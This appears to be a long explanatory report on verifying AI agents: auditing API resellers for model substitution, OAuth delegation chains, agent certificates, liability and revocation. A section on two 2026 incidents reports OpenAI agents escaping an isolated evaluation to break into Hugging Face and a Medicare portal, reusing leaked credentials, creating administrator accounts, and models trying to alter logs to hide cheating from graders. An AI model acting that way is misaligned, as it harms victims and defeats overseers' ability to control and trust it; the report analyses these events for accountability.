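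Detection is even harder when a provider mixes answers from the advertised model and a quantized one. When only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized model, a test that Cai and colleagues tried detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as the false positive rate they had set for it.

Zhang and colleagues examined resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the official services' regional restrictions. They found 17 of these resellers in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. To identify a model, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared the replies with a database of known models. At two resellers, the service sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model. One service sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

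The researchers checked the method on six services of their own, three running the advertised model and three running a substitute. It wrongly flagged the services running the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 commercial services should have failed by chance, so 11 failures are strong evidence that something was wrong.

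Four of the 11 services resembled a more expensive model than the one advertised. One resembled GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, one GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and two Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. These four results are weaker evidence of fraud because a reseller has little reason to make such a substitution deliberately.

Passing the test doesn't prove which model is running either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues can't tell what caused the difference.

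In October 2026 the company TokenRhythm Technologies published a more sensitive audit, *API-TAIL* (2026). It addresses the problem that honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it:

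z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If a reply's surprise is 52, and the model's own replies would average 40 with a standard deviation of 3, its z-score is 4. The auditor first chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the z-scores closest to zero. This removes differences that affect every reply, while replies from another model should still stand out. The auditor then counts the replies with z-scores above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than an honest provider would normally produce.

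The company tested this on 26 services that it considered honest, all offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The company then simulated cheating by mixing real replies from other models with replies from the advertised one. The table gives the share of audits that detected cheating when 20 of 200 replies came from the substitute model.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies | Ordinary replies |
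|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took at most about eight minutes on one graphics chip, so it can be repeated every week, which makes crude substitution risky for a provider. But the audit failed to detect the previous release of Qwen when the replies came from the developer's own platform at its usual settings, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. Customers would also find it hard to notice for themselves if a provider served the previous release instead of the new one.

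The company reports that an older method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected none of the 10% substitutions on short replies. The company had to adapt that method for the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. It also excluded ten services with unusual settings from its false-alarm figures, including some that add their own hidden instructions. A real auditor would encounter services like these and might falsely accuse an honest one.

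### Why closed models are hardest

Most of these methods need a copy of the model. For closed models, such as GPT-5 or Claude, only the developer and any partners it chooses have the weights.

| Evidence | Who must be trusted | What happens with a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Signed files | The publisher and the build service | Outsiders have no files to check |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and whoever supplies the expected value | The developer supplies the expected value |
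| Web proof | The notary and the model provider | It works, but shows only which service answered |
| Repeating the run | Whoever has the reference copy | Only the developer or its partners could do it |
| SVIP | The platform | The platform can't train the test without the weights |
| Watermark | The developer and the issuer | It works if the developer adds one |
| Statistical audit with a local copy | The auditor | The auditor has no copy |
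| Comparison with the official service | The auditor and the official service | It can expose a reseller, but not the developer |

Zhang and colleagues could test resellers of GPT-5 only because they could compare them with OpenAI's own service. If OpenAI changed the model behind that service, the baseline would change too. Auditors could notice that the replies differed from last month's, but they couldn't tell whether the new model should still be called GPT-5.

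If a developer published a hash of its weights and ran the model in protected hardware, attestation would let customers confirm that the same file was running every day, which would stop silent changes. But both the file and the hash would come from the developer, and customers could not check what the file contained. An independent examiner with access to the weights could test the model and sign a statement about that hash, but customers would then have to trust the examiner.

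Developers also have reasons to reveal less. Some services used to let customers adjust the probability of individual tokens. Researchers showed that this feature could expose the full probabilities behind a model's answers, which auditors could have used too. Several major providers then removed or restricted it, according to Cai and colleagues.

Acme could limit its certificate to claims that people can check. A web proof can largely support the claim "This agent calls Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's service, and its instructions have this hash," but "This agent runs Claude Haiku 4.5" depends on Anthropic's word.

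### Training data and memory

An open model's weights don't reveal what its developer trained it on. A build record could list a hash for each set of training data, but a dishonest developer could leave one out. To check the list, someone would need all the data and have to repeat the training. For a large model this could cost millions of dollars, and it would rarely produce exactly the same weights. Xu and colleagues include training data among the facts a credential can record, but none of the issuer's tests would verify it.

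The other gap is that an agent can change after its certificate is issued. An agent that keeps notes can behave differently in June from how it behaved in March, even if its model and instructions are the same. AgentDID partly addresses this by having both sides hash the conversation so far and compare the results, which shows whether the agent has lost or altered any of it. Hashing even 40 megabytes of text takes only milliseconds. But the payment company can check only text it also has, and it has no copy of the notes Acme's agent made while talking to other customers.

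Acme could publish a hash of the notes whenever they changed. The payment company would then know that the agent had written something new on Tuesday, but not whether it was a customer's new address or a false rule about refunds. To find out, the company would have to read the notes, which contain other people's private information.

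## How is an agent tied to the person it acts for?

A travel company that runs a booking agent can be the responsible party on the agent's birth certificate. But the agent may serve hundreds of travellers in a day, and the certificate names none of them, because the company signed it before they became customers. An airline that receives a booking therefore needs separate evidence of whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do.

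Suppose a traveller, Lena, authorises a booking agent to spend up to €500 on a flight to Lisbon. The agent finds a seat for €430 and hands the payment to a second agent run by a payment firm. Lena is the principal. Passing limited authority from her to the booking agent, and from the booking agent to the payment agent, is called delegation. How much the airline can learn about either step depends on the login or token it receives.

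### What the airline sees

The simplest method is for Lena to give the booking agent her airline password. The airline then can't distinguish the agent from Lena. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the IETF's standard for swapping one access token for another, calls this impersonation. The agent can also do anything else her account permits, such as spending her air miles. The airline can't enforce the €500 limit because it doesn't know about it. If Lena later denies buying the ticket, the airline's login records won't show whether she or the agent bought it.

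Lena could instead type her card number and budget into the agent's instructions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) object that enforcing the budget then depends on the model, which may act unexpectedly or be manipulated by an attacker's message. They prefer that the booking service store the card and enforce the budget.

An *on-behalf-of* token keeps the two identities apart. An authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens, receives one token for Lena and another for the agent, checks both and issues a third. The new token has Lena's identifier in its "sub" field (for subject) and the agent's in its "act" field (for actor). The airline can then apply different rules to the agent, perhaps letting it buy tickets but not change Lena's passport details. However, Jones and colleagues leave it to the authorisation server whether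 to include the actor, so a company can follow the standard and still issue tokens that hide the agent.

Lena also needs to know which agent she is approving. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft that has since expired, would have identified the specific agent in the request for her consent. She can give consent away from her computer. Otsuka and colleagues describe a method called CIBA, in which the agent sends its request to the server, which then sends a prompt to her phone. They doubt this can scale, because people can't approve requests as fast as agents can make them.

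When the booking agent brings in the payment agent, the server can issue another token, with the payment agent in the "act" field and the booking agent nested inside it.

| What the airline receives | Principal shown | Agent shown | What the airline can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's login | Lena | None | Whether an agent is involved |
| On-behalf-of token | Lena | Booking agent | What Lena asked for, beyond the permissions in the token |
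| Token for a chain | Lena | Payment agent, with the booking agent nested inside | What limits the booking agent passed on |

The airline shouldn't base its decision on the nested entry. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that earlier actors are "informational only" under the current standard. The authorisation server also writes the list of actors by itself, so if it adds the booking agent by mistake, the token contains no signature from that agent that could expose the error.

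### Putting Lena's permission in a token

South and colleagues propose a way for Lena to sign her permission herself. Their method builds on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, which lets one company, the provider, confirm a user's identity to other services.

1. Lena logs in with her provider, which issues a *user ID token*, as in an ordinary login.
2. She registers the booking agent with the provider. The *agent-ID token* contains an identifier for the agent and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
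3. She signs a *delegation token*, which contains references to the other two tokens (such as their hashes), the agent's permissions and an expiry time.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline, which verifies them through the provider before accepting the booking.

The hashes prevent anyone from attaching Lena's permission to a different agent. A birth certificate could supply the information for the agent-ID token. Lena's signature is probably harder to provide. People who log in with a password don't usually have a signing key, so Lena's phone or browser would need to create one and keep it safe.

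Listing an agent's limitations can matter as much as listing its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal. The agent can only read text, but the portal gives it a file that includes a specialist's video. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning at the end. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

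Lena probably gave her instructions in ordinary language, such as "a reasonable flight to Lisbon, not too early, under €500". South and colleagues propose having a language model turn this into structured rules, which Lena could correct and conventional software would enforce. "Reasonable" is harder to convert into a rule than the price limit. South and colleagues recommend concentrating on which accounts, files and services an agent can reach, because these are easier to list than everything it might do with them.

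The limits hold even if an attacker tricks the agent, although the agent could still buy Lena a bad ticket for €499. South and colleagues leave two practical problems open. They don't test how accurately a model translates instructions into rules, and they acknowledge that users who receive too many approval requests start granting them without reading them.

### Why authority can only shrink

Lena allowed the booking agent to spend €500, so it shouldn't be able to give the payment agent permission to spend €1,000. Otsuka and colleagues call this principle *scope attenuation*. If A₁ is the set of actions that Lena permits the booking agent to take, A₂ the set that the booking agent permits the payment agent to take, and so on down the chain, then at every step:

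Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ

A later permission can allow only actions that the earlier one allowed. The booking agent could pass on permission to pay up to €430 for this ticket, or up to the full €500, but it couldn't permit anything that Lena hadn't allowed.

A computer can check this easily if both permissions use the same terms. But Jones and colleagues describe the meaning of scopes (the permissions listed in a token) as "service specific", so each company can define its own. Suppose the travel company's server records Lena's permission as flight.buy, with a maximum of €500. The payment firm's server has only two permissions, pay.small for up to €100 and pay.standard for up to €1,000. When the booking agent hands over the payment, the firm's software has to convert flight.buy into one of these. Only pay.standard covers a €430 fare, so the software chooses that:

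{payments up to €1,000} ⊄ {payments up to €500}

If the fare rises to €780 before the payment goes through, the airline receives a validly signed token with Lena in "sub", the payment agent in "act" and pay.standard as the scope. The price is within that scope, so the airline accepts the payment. Even if the token listed both permissions, the airline couldn't detect the violation by comparing their names. It would have to know what each company means by them.

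*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an individual IETF draft from June, requires companies to agree on such meanings or convert between them explicitly. Its own example shows how difficult this is. A shopping agent gives a second agent a policy that allows only the action "cart_op". The second agent then gives a third agent a policy that allows "inventory_check" for item 123. The draft presents this as a valid chain, but read literally, the policies give the third agent a permission that the second never had. A person might guess that checking stock is part of managing a shopping cart, but software needs somebody to define it that way.

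Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fully comparing complex policies may be computationally intractable. The receiving server may then rely on the first server's signature as evidence that the first server did the check.

The subset rule also fails to protect a shared budget. Suppose Lena's €500 has to cover both her flight and her hotel, and the booking agent authorises a flight agent and a hotel agent to spend up to €500 each. Neither permission is broader than Lena's, but together the two agents could spend €1,000. Preventing this requires a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposed in October, keeps one by reserving the amount of each payment against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. If the flight agent reserves €430, the hotel agent can spend only the remaining €70, even if both requests arrive at once.

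### Signing every step

The draft by Liu and colleagues would give the airline a signed history of the chain. The booking agent asks the authorisation server for a token for the payment agent. The server checks that the booking agent's own token is valid and allows delegation, that the payment agent is genuine, and that the requested scope is no wider than the existing one. It then adds a record to the new token that identifies both agents, gives the time, and can include the permissions and a short description of the task. The server must sign the record, and the draft recommends that the booking agent sign it too. Together, the signatures prevent a dishonest server from inventing a delegation and the booking agent from later denying one.

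The server can also pause to ask Lena for approval. The draft recommends this when an agent hands work to an agent she hasn't approved before, when the task is risky, or when the work moves to another company. All three apply here, so Lena would normally see the payment agent's identity and permissions before approving the handover. She could avoid the interruption by approving this kind of delegation in advance.

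To check the token, the airline verifies the signatures and confirms that the agent that received authority in each record is the one that passes it on in the next. The last recipient must be the agent that presents the token. The airline also compares the permissions at each step and checks whether any agent's authority has been withdrawn.

In practice, the airline might not be able to compare the permissions. Liu and colleagues make the scope field in each record optional, and their simplest version puts the scope only in the token. The airline would then see what the payment agent may do, but not what the booking agent before it was allowed to do. It would have to trust that the server enforced the rule.

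Lena's approval isn't one of the records either, because the history begins when the booking agent delegates to another party. A record can include a reference to her consent, and a related draft describes how to attach evidence of it. Without that evidence, the airline depends on the authorisation server to establish that she approved.

The draft is also inconsistent about chains that cross company boundaries. In one place, Liu and colleagues tell the airline to check each record with the key of the server that issued it. In another, they say the receiving company's server re-signs the earlier records, so the airline can check them all with that server's key. The second method is simpler, but the airline would have to trust the last server about everything that happened before, except where the agents had added their own signatures.

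Long chains also make tokens larger. Each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes, so the draft's recommended maximum of five steps could add as much as 5 kilobytes. Tokens are usually sent in a request's headers, and many web systems limit all the headers together to about 8 kilobytes. A token could carry a link to the history instead, but this would require an extra request.

The travel company may also not want the airline to know which contractors it uses. The draft by Prasad and colleagues addresses this by letting a company show the whole chain, part of it or only the current agent. In the basic version, the authorisation server vouches for the chain. In the stronger version, each agent signs its own step, and a running hash links the steps so that an auditor can verify the sequence later. Hiding part of the chain limits what the airline can check. If it accepts bookings only from certain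 travel agents, it can't apply that rule to a token that shows only the payment agent. The draft also leaves out business authorisation, so even a perfect chain wouldn't show whether €430 was within Lena's budget.

Software first needs a common way to represent these relationships. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications don't consistently represent an agent acting for someone else across token types. That draft covers the current token, and a companion, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, adds optional receipts for earlier steps in the delegation. All of these are proposals, and they overlap enough that two companies could each adopt a different one and be unable to read each other's delegation chains.

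### Has anyone deployed a longer proof?

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues claimed that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth step of a delegation chain. That claim is too broad if it includes older software. Physicists have long used *proxy certificates*, standardised by the IETF in 2004, to let computing jobs act for them. A researcher's key signs a short-lived certificate for a job, the job's key can sign another, and a distant computer can follow the signatures back to the researcher. But these certificates often pass on most or all of the researcher's rights, so they don't prove that the researcher approved a specific action. They also work among institutions that have already agreed which certificate authorities to trust.

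The claim is more convincing for AI agents that move between companies. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. The paper treats repeated delegation and agents that act for several users as separate topics. It advises using established standards such as OAuth 2.0 now, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*. Identity Week's *OpenID Foundation whitepaper exposes critical AI agent security gaps* reports that the paper casts doubt on security standards even in simple cases and concludes that agents can't yet work independently, work across companies or handle complex sharing of permissions.

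The draft by Liu and colleagues appeared in June 2026, after Otsuka and colleagues made their claim. Prasad and colleagues published versions of their draft in April and June. Both proposals show how a protocol could supply much of the missing proof, but they are individual drafts, not deployed standards.

Also in June, Proof, which sells identity verification, launched a protocol called x401. According to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*, a service first lists what it needs to know. The airline, for example, could ask for proof that a verified adult authorised the purchase. The agent presents a credential and an authorisation, and the airline checks who issued the credential, what it proves, and whether the authorisation covers this purchase. Lena could prove that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth.

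This strengthens the first link in the chain, because the airline would know that a verified person stood behind the account. It also lets each service decide which issuers to accept, so Proof wouldn't have to vouch for everyone. But the announcement only describes a person giving authority to an agent. It doesn't explain how the payment agent would prove that its authority came from the booking agent. Adoption was also at an early stage. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* quotes Proof's claim to have "the first live implementation", and Proof still planned to submit x401 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

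Payment protocols may offer a way around the problem. According to *Provable Authority*, users of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) authorise a transaction by signing a mandate, which is tied to the transaction's contents by a hash. If Lena signed a mandate for this seat on this flight at €430, the airline could verify her approval however many agents had passed it along. The mandate wouldn't show which agents those were, but none of them could change the flight or the price without invalidating her signature. The airline would also have to accept each mandate only once, or a second agent could use it to buy another ticket. Lena would need to see the final price before signing, which would be tiresome if her agents made fifty purchases a day.

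## Does it show who is responsible for harm?

Suppose an agent deletes 4,000 customer orders from Beacon's database, and Beacon wants to know who will pay for the damage. If the agent has a DNSid certificate, Beacon can try to trace it from an entry in its server log. If the entry contains the agent's identifier, Beacon can use it to find the responsible party's domain, and then the domain's *registrant*, the person or organisation that registered it. Beacon then has to connect the registrant to somebody it can sue.

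### From a log entry to a name

The log entry helps only if Beacon's server recorded the identifier and kept the agent's signature. Many servers record only a network address and an account name, so if the agent logged in with a stolen password, the entry names the customer whose password was stolen. An agent might also tamper with the log. In its technical report on an attack by its agents in July 2026, OpenAI says that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. Beacon should keep its log where agents can't change it.

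The step from the identifier to the domain is more reliable because the responsible party has signed the DNSid record, but it still depends on the lifecycle log. If that log is permanently lost, Ihsanullah allows verifiers to confirm the link between agent and responsible party only from saved copies.

Under DNSid, the registrant of the domain named in an agent's record is accountable for the agent. Ihsanullah requires this registrant to be a real person or organisation, never another agent. Otherwise one agent could name a second as responsible and the second could name a third, and Beacon might never find anyone who could pay for the harm. But Beacon's software can't check whether the registrant meets this requirement. It can only check the domain and the signature, and an agent with access to a payment card could probably register a domain by itself.

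Beacon therefore relies on what the registrant told the company that sold the domain. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, requires these companies, called registrars, to verify a new registrant's email address or phone number within 15 days, but it doesn't require them to see a passport or consult a company register.

Evidence on the accuracy of these records is mixed and fairly old. In a 2010 study for ICANN, NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, rated only 23% of 1,419 registrations as fully accurate. That strict standard required the researchers to reach the registrant and get confirmation. ICANN's own later checks, which ended in 2018, found a working email address or phone number in nearly every record. They didn't test whether the registrant's name was real, so a fraudster with a free email account would have passed.

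The records have also become harder to see. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, registrars removed most contact details from the public register. Interisle, a consulting firm, estimated in 2021 that the public could not identify the registrants of about 86% of domains with endings such as .com, up from 24% before the change. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity now requires registrars to verify registration data and to answer lawful requests for it within 72 hours, but the rule doesn't help much if the registrar is outside the EU.

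### Names that hide their owners

Some of this secrecy is deliberate in DNSid. Ihsanullah treats each agent's name as a pseudonym that the right authority can trace to the responsible party. Casual observers see only the name, and may need help from a registrar or a court to find out who is responsible. A company can also register a separate domain for each agent, so that outsiders can't easily tell that the agents belong together. It may have good reasons to do so. Acme, for example, might not want its competitors to know which parts its purchasing agent is looking for.

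Often a verifier can determine only a domain, although the draft's main promise is that it can determine who is accountable for an agent. If the domain is a random string of letters and numbers, Beacon has proof that the domain's owner accepted responsibility but doesn't know who the owner is.

Trying to identify the person behind a pseudonym can take years and still fail. Under ICANN's contract with registrars, a registrant that lets someone else use a domain, as a privacy service does, accepts liability for harm unless it identifies the user within seven days of receiving reasonable evidence of the harm. Daniel Balsam won a judgment of about $1.1 million over spam advertising a website but couldn't collect the money. He relied on this rule to sue the registrar Tucows, whose privacy service concealed the site's operator. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled against him because he wasn't a party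 to ICANN's contract and had no right to enforce it.

Tracing an order to the person who gave it takes more steps when a platform hosts agents for its customers, because the certificate names only the platform. Beacon would need the platform to have kept internal records and to hand them over, and the customer may have signed up under a false name. But Beacon could find and sue a large platform much more easily than an anonymous customer, and the platform can shut the agent down before the legal dispute is settled.

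All of this assumes that the agent showed a certificate. In the two best-documented cases of agents breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026, investigators traced the agents by other means.

### Tracing two intrusions in 2026

OpenAI ran the agents in both cases. In one, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, an agent opened files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

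| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 19 June in Australia, 18 June in California |
| Victim noticed | Week of 13 July | 11 September, on reading OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned who was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |
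| Time from first access to telling the victim | 9 days | 83 days |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) shows how much a victim can know about an attack without knowing who is behind it. The company logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and reconstructed the sequence in hours with the help of a language model. It knew that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack and which credentials they had taken, but it didn't know which model they ran on. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and its disclosure named no suspect.

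OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity in an internal evaluation, but they didn't connect it to the attack at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

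Neither company could settle the matter from its own records alone. The server name, the closest thing in this case to an agent's identifier, did point to OpenAI, but Hugging Face may not have found it by 16 July or may not have realised what it meant.

A certificate would probably not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, so it had no reason to give them certificates for dealing with outsiders. Even if the agents had had certificates, they could have chosen not to show them. They used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed and did some of their work through other people's accounts, so a log entry would have led first to an innocent user.

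Separate identities might have been more useful inside OpenAI. Many research programs shared one credential for an internal software store where the agents left messages for each other. This credential had the same weakness as a shared API key. OpenAI stopped giving it to new programs in early July, before the attack. But the agents had learned to create accounts for themselves, and responders later deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had made. An identity scheme that covers only the accounts a company issues would have missed these accounts.

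Tracing activity to its source doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and traced the activity to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Two weeks later, the evaluation's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The Medicare case took far longer, mainly because the victim didn't know about the breach. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then broke into the portal, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's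 systems hadn't detected the breach. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August but waited 29 more days before telling the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed the warning to a public tip-off address, where nobody noticed it for a day and a half. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

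A certificate is easier to imagine in this case, because a research agent that visits public websites is the kind of program that would normally carry one. OpenAI could also have had its own network sign every outgoing request, as Web Bot Auth allows, instead of leaving the choice to the agent. The agent could then have avoided the signature only by finding another way onto the internet, as the agents in July did. A signing network would still cover agents that misbehave over their normal connection.

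If the requests had been signed, anyone checking Services Australia's log could have identified OpenAI. However, nobody had a reason to check before September. A certificate also gives the victim a way to contact the operator, but here the operator already knew who the victim was and needed a better way to reach them.

### Attribution is not liability

Knowing who ran an agent doesn't settle whether that party broke the law or has to pay. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

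Many laws against computer intrusion depend on intent. One Australian offence of unauthorised access, for instance, applies only to a person who meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. An agent isn't a person in law, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted it to enter the portal. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the breach raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should consider enforcing their existing intrusion laws before writing new ones.

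Australia hasn't tested this. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That article also says the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law", but the police statement doesn't support such a firm conclusion. The government's view is hard to judge because it published 18 recommendations from its review but not the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out.

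### What the law already says about deployers

Lack of intent is less of an obstacle in civil law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. The official commentary treats the program as a tool and generally holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. If Acme's purchasing agent orders 10,000 bolts from Beacon instead of 1,000, Acme can't escape the contract merely by saying that no employee approved it. It might still have other defences, for instance if Beacon knew the order was a mistake.

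Beacon would first have to show that the order came from Acme. The model statute lets it do this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. Proving where an order came from is probably the clearest use of a certificate in court. A valid signature from a key that Acme registered for its agent would be good evidence that the order came from Acme's systems, though Acme could argue that a thief had copied the key.

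The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a normal ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

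The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the claim was small, but other courts would find its reasoning hard to reject. A company that uses a program on its website to answer customers is responsible for the answers. Nobody needed a certificate to connect the chatbot to Air Canada because it was on Air Canada's own site. It becomes difficult to tell who an agent belongs to only when it deals with strangers outside its operator's site.

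For some injuries, the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, expressly including software and AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous rules. A victim must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

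Beacon couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its 4,000 deleted orders. The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data that they don't use for work. It also excludes purely financial losses, and so most of the mistakes a billing or booking agent is likely to make. Those are still covered by contract and negligence law, which differ from country to country. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

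The directive also gives distributors a financial reason to identify where a product came from. If a victim can't find a manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A company that sells agents would therefore benefit from keeping good records of where each agent came from.

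### What a name on the certificate adds

Ihsanullah defines the responsible party as the one that registered the agent, "bears responsibility for its behavior" and can revoke it. This definition comes from a draft technical standard and doesn't create a legal duty by itself. A court would apply the relevant statute or contract, and treat Acme's signature as evidence that Acme had accepted some connection with the agent.

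Such evidence would still be valuable against a company that denies any connection to the agent. Ramil and colleagues list such denials among the threats their identity scheme is meant to counter, because an owner could otherwise profit from an agent and disown it when something goes wrong. An issuance event signed with Acme's key would make Acme's denial much less believable.

But the named party may not be the one at fault. The draft separates responsibility from control of the running agent. Acme may have agreed to answer for a contractor's payroll agent, and the contractor may have introduced the error that deleted Beacon's orders. The cause could also be a defect in the model, a customer's instruction or a hijacker's message. Beacon would start with Acme, which could try to recover the money from the others. Under DNSid, a hosting platform would be in the same position as Acme, even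 if its terms of service say that customers are responsible for what their agents do.

Identifying the responsible party also helps little if they can't pay. They might be a company with no assets, created to take on the liability. Ramil and colleagues propose tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance, partly because a single malicious transaction can empty a shared fund before any dispute process begins. This makes more sense for a trading agent with a known budget than for an agent that could delete a database, because the possible damage is hard to estimate.

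Legislators could make whoever is named on an agent's certificate liable for harm the agent causes. New York has a similar law for cars. The owner is generally liable for the negligence of anyone who drives the car with permission, so finding the registered owner often means finding someone who has to pay. Such a law for agents would make the certificate far more useful to victims, but it would also give careless operators a strong reason to keep their names off one.

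Australia plans instead to impose duties directly on AI companies. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that the government wants to introduce a law in 2027 under which a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The review is more cautious than the headline, recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline and options for a crime of failing to prevent harm. Such a crime could apply to a company that never intended its agent to break in anywhere.

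OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to tell the victim. In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline would have helped more than a certificate. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so with a three-day limit, for example, the warning would have come about four weeks earlier.

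## How is a certificate revoked?

If a thief copies the private key of Acme's billing agent and signs false invoices with it, a customer who checks only the signature can't tell them from real ones. A DNSid record has no expiry date, so the fraud could continue for years unless Acme revokes the certificate. Acme can announce a revocation in seconds, but this protects only customers who check for revocations.

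### Do earlier signatures still count?

Acme might revoke a certificate because somebody stole the key, the agent misbehaved, Acme has no more work for the agent, or Acme learned that an issuer should never have signed the certificate. A customer with old signed invoices needs to know which of these happened.

| Reason | Do earlier signatures count? | What the customer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
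| Stolen key | Yes, if they clearly predate the theft | When the theft happened, and when each document first existed |
| Misbehaving agent | They are genuine, but the work may be wrong | When the misbehaviour began |
| Retired agent | Yes | That the agent signed before it retired |
| Issuer's mistake | They show who held the key, but the certificate's other claims may always have been false | Which claims the issuer got wrong |

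Suppose the thief copied the key on 20 March and Acme revoked the certificate on 26 March. Beacon's own records show that one invoice arrived on 14 March, before the theft, so Beacon can still rely on its signature. Another invoice is also dated 14 March but arrived on 27 March. The thief may have backdated it, so Beacon should treat it as suspect.

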